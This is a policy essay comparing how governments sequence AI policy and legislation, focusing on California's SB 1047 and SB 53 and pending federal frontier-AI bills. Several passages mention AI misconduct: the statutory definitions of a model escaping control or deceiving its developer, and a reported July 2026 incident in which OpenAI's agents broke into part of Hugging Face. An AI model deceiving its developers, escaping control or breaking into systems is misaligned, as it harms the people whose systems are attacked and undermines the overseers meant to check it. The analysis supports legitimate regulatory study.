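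The draft's gaps on liability were a bigger problem than its references. It proposed an "AI insurance superfund" to compensate people when it is unclear who is liable, which was bolder than Kenya's decision to leave liability to future legislation. But as DLA Piper points out, the draft didn't specify who would pay into the fund or how officials would calculate compensation. It also left open whether companies would be liable without fault and whether they could contract out of liability. A lawyer drafting a bill from it would have had to settle these questions without guidance.

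The episode shows a risk of putting policy first, but not that the order is wrong, since carelessness can ruin a bill too. The government had planned to adopt the policy first and publish requirements for high-risk AI in 2026/27, so withdrawing the draft held up the later steps. In May, DLA Piper expected a delay, possibly a considerable one. But the draft was easy to withdraw because no company had started to comply with it and no court had interpreted it. South Africans also kept the protection of their existing data protection act, which limits some decisions that computers make about people without human involvement.

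### Britain relies on principles

The British government adopted an AI policy without passing a statute. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including safety, fairness and the chance to contest a decision, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. Ministers thought a new act might stifle innovation. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles once parliament had time, but never introduced one.

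Britain's written AI policy did not stay stable. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but did not introduce a bill containing those rules. When parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on the regulation of AI in September 2026, three and a half years after the white paper, Britain still had no general AI act.

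Parliament legislated about AI anyway, while passing other laws. The Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, so a lender can now make most such decisions if it offers safeguards such as human review. During the bill's passage, both houses also voted on how artists and AI companies should share the gains from AI. The House of Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training, but the Commons rejected this each time, and the government promised reports instead.

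Britain's experience also gives some evidence of how far older law can regulate AI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. Police forces revised their policies and kept using the technology. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated law.

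### Too few cases, and too recent

| Place | Order taken | Value question left open | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Guidelines 2019, white paper 2020, act 2024 | How much remaining risk is acceptable | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028, new ban added |
| Colorado | Act 2024, task force policy, new act 2026 | Whether companies answer for unintended discrimination | New act dropped the duty to prevent it |
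| Canada | Bill 2022 | Which systems count as high-impact | Bill lapsed in 2025, narrower chatbot bill in 2026 |
| Japan | Act 2025, then the plan it required | Who pays for harm | Cabinet adopted the plan in December 2025 |
| South Korea | Ethics standards 2020, act passed 2024 | Whether firms that only use AI owe duties to the people affected | Fines on hold for at least a year |
| South Africa | Draft policy 2026 | Who is liable, and who pays for the compensation fund | Draft withdrawn after 16 days |
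| United Kingdom | White paper 2023, no general act | Whether to bind the makers of the most powerful models | Promised bill not introduced |

Only four of these places have passed a general statute, too few to give strong evidence on whether policy should come first. If exactly two of the four failed, and failure had nothing to do with order, there would still be a one-in-six chance that those two were the ones passed without a policy. The actual record is less clear-cut, because the EU prepared for years and Colorado hardly at all, and both postponed their main duties.

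The table also describes what governments did with their legal texts, since hardly anyone has experience of the rules themselves. It can't show whether any job applicant in Seoul or Denver got a fairer decision. A later change to a law isn't necessarily a failure. Germany's 1990 revision improved its data protection act, and Colorado's governor and consumer groups would disagree about whether the 2026 change fixed the state's law or weakened it.

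Governments also choose whether to write a policy or a law first for reasons that affect how the law turns out. Colorado's legislature meets for about four months a year, while the EU's institutions work on a bill for as long as it takes. A short session makes it harder to write a policy first and makes mistakes in the act more likely, so mistakes blamed on the order may come from the short session.

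The seven cases are also not independent of one another. Colorado borrowed from the EU, and every government had to react to ChatGPT in the same months. From 2025, most of them worried more than before about falling behind in AI. That worry may explain the EU's postponement, Colorado's repeal and the UK's lack of a bill better than the order of policy and law does.

Comparing two parts of the same act avoids some of these problems, because one legislature wrote both under the same pressure. In the EU, the carefully prepared duties for high-risk systems are late, while the improvised chapter on AI models started on time. But only a few dozen companies build such models, and a single office supervises them, whereas thousands of companies sell high-risk systems, supervised by 27 national governments. That difference could explain the delay regardless of which part came first.

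## What frontier AI rules must decide now and what they can leave open

California offers a cleaner comparison than any of these seven places. Within a year, its governor vetoed a bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), asked experts for a policy, and signed a second bill that drew on their report. The same state senator sponsored both bills to address the same dangers, so the differences between them give some idea of what the policy changed.

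### A veto, a report and a lighter law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he told a reporter, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, who followed it for a European legal database.

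Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used for risky purposes. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He was asking for evidence about the technology and did not address how much risk Californians should accept.

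Newsom then convened a working group led by three academics: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, took no side on any particular bill. It recommended a principle of "trust but verify", under which the state should make companies disclose what they know about their models and have others check it, because companies know the most about them. The experts cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

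Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law adopts key elements of the experts' report.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100m to train a model | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only above $500m in yearly revenue |
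| Main duty | Prevent critical harm, and release no model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audit | Required | The company explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Who updates the scope | A state board, by regulation | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1m |

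SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Every three months or so, the largest developers must send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

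The main change replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty for companies to explain how they try to prevent it. That follows the experts' advice, and it won over some of the industry. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, supported the bill, though several trade groups still opposed it or wanted amendments.

Some of the law's lightness came from bargaining, though. To meet opponents' objections, legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update the law's scope by regulation. The experts had wanted outside checks and a way to replace the law's metrics. California's policy was written, recent and requested by the governor himself, yet legislators cut back its "verify" half within three months. South Africa's telephone timetable was similarly cut back between its white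 paper and its act.

SB 53 also does not address Newsom's objection to the bill he vetoed, which was that it overlooked smaller models. It uses the same computing threshold, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties. A startup with $400 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety plan, even if its model is dangerous.

### New York, Illinois and three bills in Congress

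New York and Illinois have since passed laws built on the same three elements of transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audits that California's legislators had removed.

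The federal government has policies on frontier AI but no statute. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and not to create a new AI regulator. In June, President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

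The accord might work like Britain's Voluntary Licensing Authority, which let legislators see how the limit on embryo research worked in practice before they voted. But American legislators will learn much less from AI auditors who report only to the companies that hire them.

Three main bills were before Congress or in draft at the start of December, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws alone, which is the opposite of what the White House requested in March.

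| Bill | Main duties | Who may block a model | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | The federal government, if the model is dangerous | The regulator designs the evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval before release, with independent organisations checking the model | The federal government, by refusing approval | The regulator designs the evaluations behind each approval |
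| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government testing inside companies, before internal use as well as release | The Commerce Secretary | The government sets the safety standards, and may limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). By July they had narrowed the override. Trahan's latest version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

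Congress may pass none of them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, senators from both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

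### How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable

Any complete law on frontier AI has to settle how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, who must prove that a model is safe, and how to weigh the benefits lost to delay. It also has to settle who pays for harm and whether companies may publish a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

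SB 53 seems to answer the question about risk by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

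The definition in SB 53 sets how large a disaster must be for the law to apply. An earlier version set the figure at more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so legislators did consider size. But the definition doesn't state how likely a disaster may be before a company must hold a model back. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and another has a one-in-ten chance of helping with an attack that kills sixty. The first causes 1,000 deaths on average and the second six, so someone who counts expected deaths would stop the first. Someone who thinks no company should run a 10% risk of mass killing would stop the second. SB 53 requires both developers to describe how they handle the risk but lets each set its own threshold.

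Even the size threshold involves a choice about values. SB 53 counts harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident, so ten incidents that kill 40 people each would not qualify. The June federal draft left out that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover risks from the army's lawful use of a model.

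The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers more than SB 53. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to define in advance which risks are acceptable, to allow a margin of safety, and not to proceed with a model whose risks fail the test. SB 53 leaves open which risks are acceptable. The code also covers harmful manipulation of people, which California's definition omits. But each company writes its own criteria, and although the Commission's AI Office can challenge them, Europeans have not voted on how much risk they will accept from OpenAI or Google.

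The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Members who disagree about what is acceptable could all vote for that wording. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal modelled on the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens, would instead give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires. That would move the choice of what is acceptable from companies to officials, who would have little time to make it.

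### Proof, delay, weights and payment

Bills on frontier AI differ most clearly over whether the developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before release, so doubt would count against the company. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, that bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous, and the judge would give no special weight to the department's view.

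Anthropic's draft is also one-sided on the question of delay. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

An example shows why this weighing is hard. Suppose that delaying a model's release for a month of testing costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits. If the feared catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the delay is worthwhile when testing cuts its probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. If it would do $1 billion of damage, the minimum in SB 53, the delay isn't worthwhile even if testing prevents a disaster that was certain to happen. A law that treats both as "catastrophic risk" gives a regulator no basis for deciding when to require the delay. Many people would also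 reject the calculation, because they would pay far more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which a country might not recover.

SB 53 barely touches the release of weights. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report and may then release the weights. Nobody can recall the copies. If a law leaves out credit scoring, a later legislature can still regulate it, but leaving out weights lets each company make a permanent choice for everybody. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, regulators would presumably decide case by case, through each approval.

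California's fines go to the state, and victims have to rely on ordinary law for compensation. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company would usually have to show that the developer had been careless. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, settling who is liable, which the draft policies of Kenya and South Africa left open.

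### Which rules can come first

Legislators can pass some rules before settling all five questions. Four tests help separate the rules that can come early from those that depend on an agreed answer. The table applies these tests to the six most common provisions.

| Provision | Can it be undone? | Do people with different reasons support it? | Does it produce information? | What does delay cost? |
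|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Widely | Some, chosen by the companies | Gaps in the record |
| Incident reports | Yes | Widely | A lot, if near misses count | Lessons from each missed incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Widely | Yes, above all what companies would hide | Employees stay silent |
| Outside audits | Less easily, once auditors depend on the work | Mostly, but people disagree about standards | Yes, if reliable tests exist | Moderate |
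| Approval before release | With difficulty, since approved firms gain from it | Less | Yes, through testing | Unknown, perhaps very large |
| Limits on capability growth | In law, yes, but a lost lead may not come back | Least | Little | Very large if AI soon automates its own development, otherwise small |

Published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection do well on all four tests. A legislature that changes its mind can repeal them, and companies will mainly have done some paperwork and given up some privacy. They also help legislators learn, which postponement alone does not. In the example of the two credit audits, waiting made sense only if it was likely to reveal the right answer, and a reporting law makes that more likely.

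Whether these rules produce useful information depends on how they define an incident. Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was deliberately testing for deception. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face in July 2026, so under these definitions OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in that way. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The June federal draft did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the break-in. A legislature that wants evidence should start with near misses, as aviation regulators do, because a report that comes after fifty deaths is too late.

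Enforcement is the other weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the top fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

Audits are a harder case, because people agree that outsiders should check the companies but disagree about what to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not exist yet. This is a good reason to start with simple audits of whether a company followed its own published plan, and to add judgements about a model's safety later. Somebody also has to license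 the auditors. Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Approval before release and limits on capability growth do depend on a normative policy, because an official can't refuse a licence without some idea of how much risk is too much. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI centre limit how fast a company's models improve, which could stop companies from fully automating AI research. The centre would have to weigh future cures and inventions against the danger of losing control, and Americans have not agreed on that trade-off. Its judgement would also have to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

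Legislators might reasonably start with measurement here too. A bill described by Rep. Whitesides's office would have the centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

But waiting for agreement on licences could be disastrous if a dangerous model arrives first. An emergency power to halt one model for a limited time avoids much of this risk. If officials wrongly stop a harmless model for a month, the public loses a month of its benefits, but the harm from failing to stop a dangerous one might be irreparable. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get that power almost at once, while most other duties would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that wait the bill's biggest problem. It is long, but part of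 it may be unavoidable if regulators still have to invent the tests.

### How the four camps would judge this

California partly supports the case for settling policy first. The experts' report gave Wiener a design that the governor would sign, and the new law took effect only fifteen months after the veto. The policy-first argument is strongest for licences and capability limits, where officials most need guidance. It is weak for incident reports, since a company can count break-ins before anyone has decided what number is acceptable.

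Law-first advocates can answer that there would have been no working group without a bill to veto. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers. But SB 53 should disappoint these advocates, because legislators could pass it without deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept. MONITOR would at least make senators vote on whether a company should need permission.

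The SAFE AI Act is the best example for those who think binding law doesn't need agreed values, because its sponsors support it for different reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs, a Democrat from California, argues that no industry should police itself. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants clear rules, an outside check and room for her state to act. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, writes of a safer future for the world. But the coalition is small, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills. The SAFE AI Act includes capability limits as well as disclosure, so its sponsors may stop agreeing when they debate how strict the limits should be.

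People who would rather wait have moved closer to the other camps on frontier AI than on any other subject. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Thierer's conditions for acting early also include catastrophic and irreversible harm. Most of this camp would still oppose licences, which large companies can obtain more easily than small ones, and could argue that officials would be guessing because test methods are missing.

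It is still uncertain whether disclosure rules help people decide. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that, by generating evidence, SB 53 eases the dilemma between acting on thin evidence and acting too late. Cuéllar, one of the paper's writers, has since joined Anthropic, so this is not an outside view. California's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, due from January 2027, will be an early test.

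### Updating the rules, and the risk of a weak first law

California's 10²⁶ threshold may become outdated, as the definition of a modified crop did. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is far below California's threshold and just above the EU's, which is 10²⁵. After three years the model would fall below both, although it would be just as dangerous.

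The EU can deal with risky models that fall below its threshold without a new act. Its regulator may also consider the number of users, the size of the training data and test results, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. In California, the technology department will send the legislature recommendations every year from 2027, but the law changes only if legislators act on them. This resembles a review clause. In 1977 the American privacy commissioners gave Congress similar advice on the definition of a "system of records", and Congress ignored it. The power that California's attorney general lost would have made correction easier.

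A weak law can also stand in the way of a better one. Hashim makes this argument against Anthropic's draft, which would override the main state laws on frontier AI and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for safe models or for auditors. Only another act of Congress could then strengthen the rules. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

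SB 53 provides some evidence against the general fear that a weak law will block stronger ones. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the weaker sequel to SB 1047, yet Illinois later required audits, and the federal bills of December 2026 are stronger than the June draft. A series of AI incidents that summer probably did more to cause this than California's example. But SB 53 didn't block these efforts, because it was only one state's law and left other legislatures free to go further.

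An override could change that. Its supporters fairly argue that a company can't easily follow fifty different rules for the same model. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, quotes the Democrat Scott Peters on the need for uniform standards. If Congress overrides the states, it could limit the damage from a weak first law by giving a regulator power to raise the standards, or by ending the override on a fixed date, as the June draft did after three years. States would then regain their powers if Congress failed to act again, though three years is a long time to wait for a correction.
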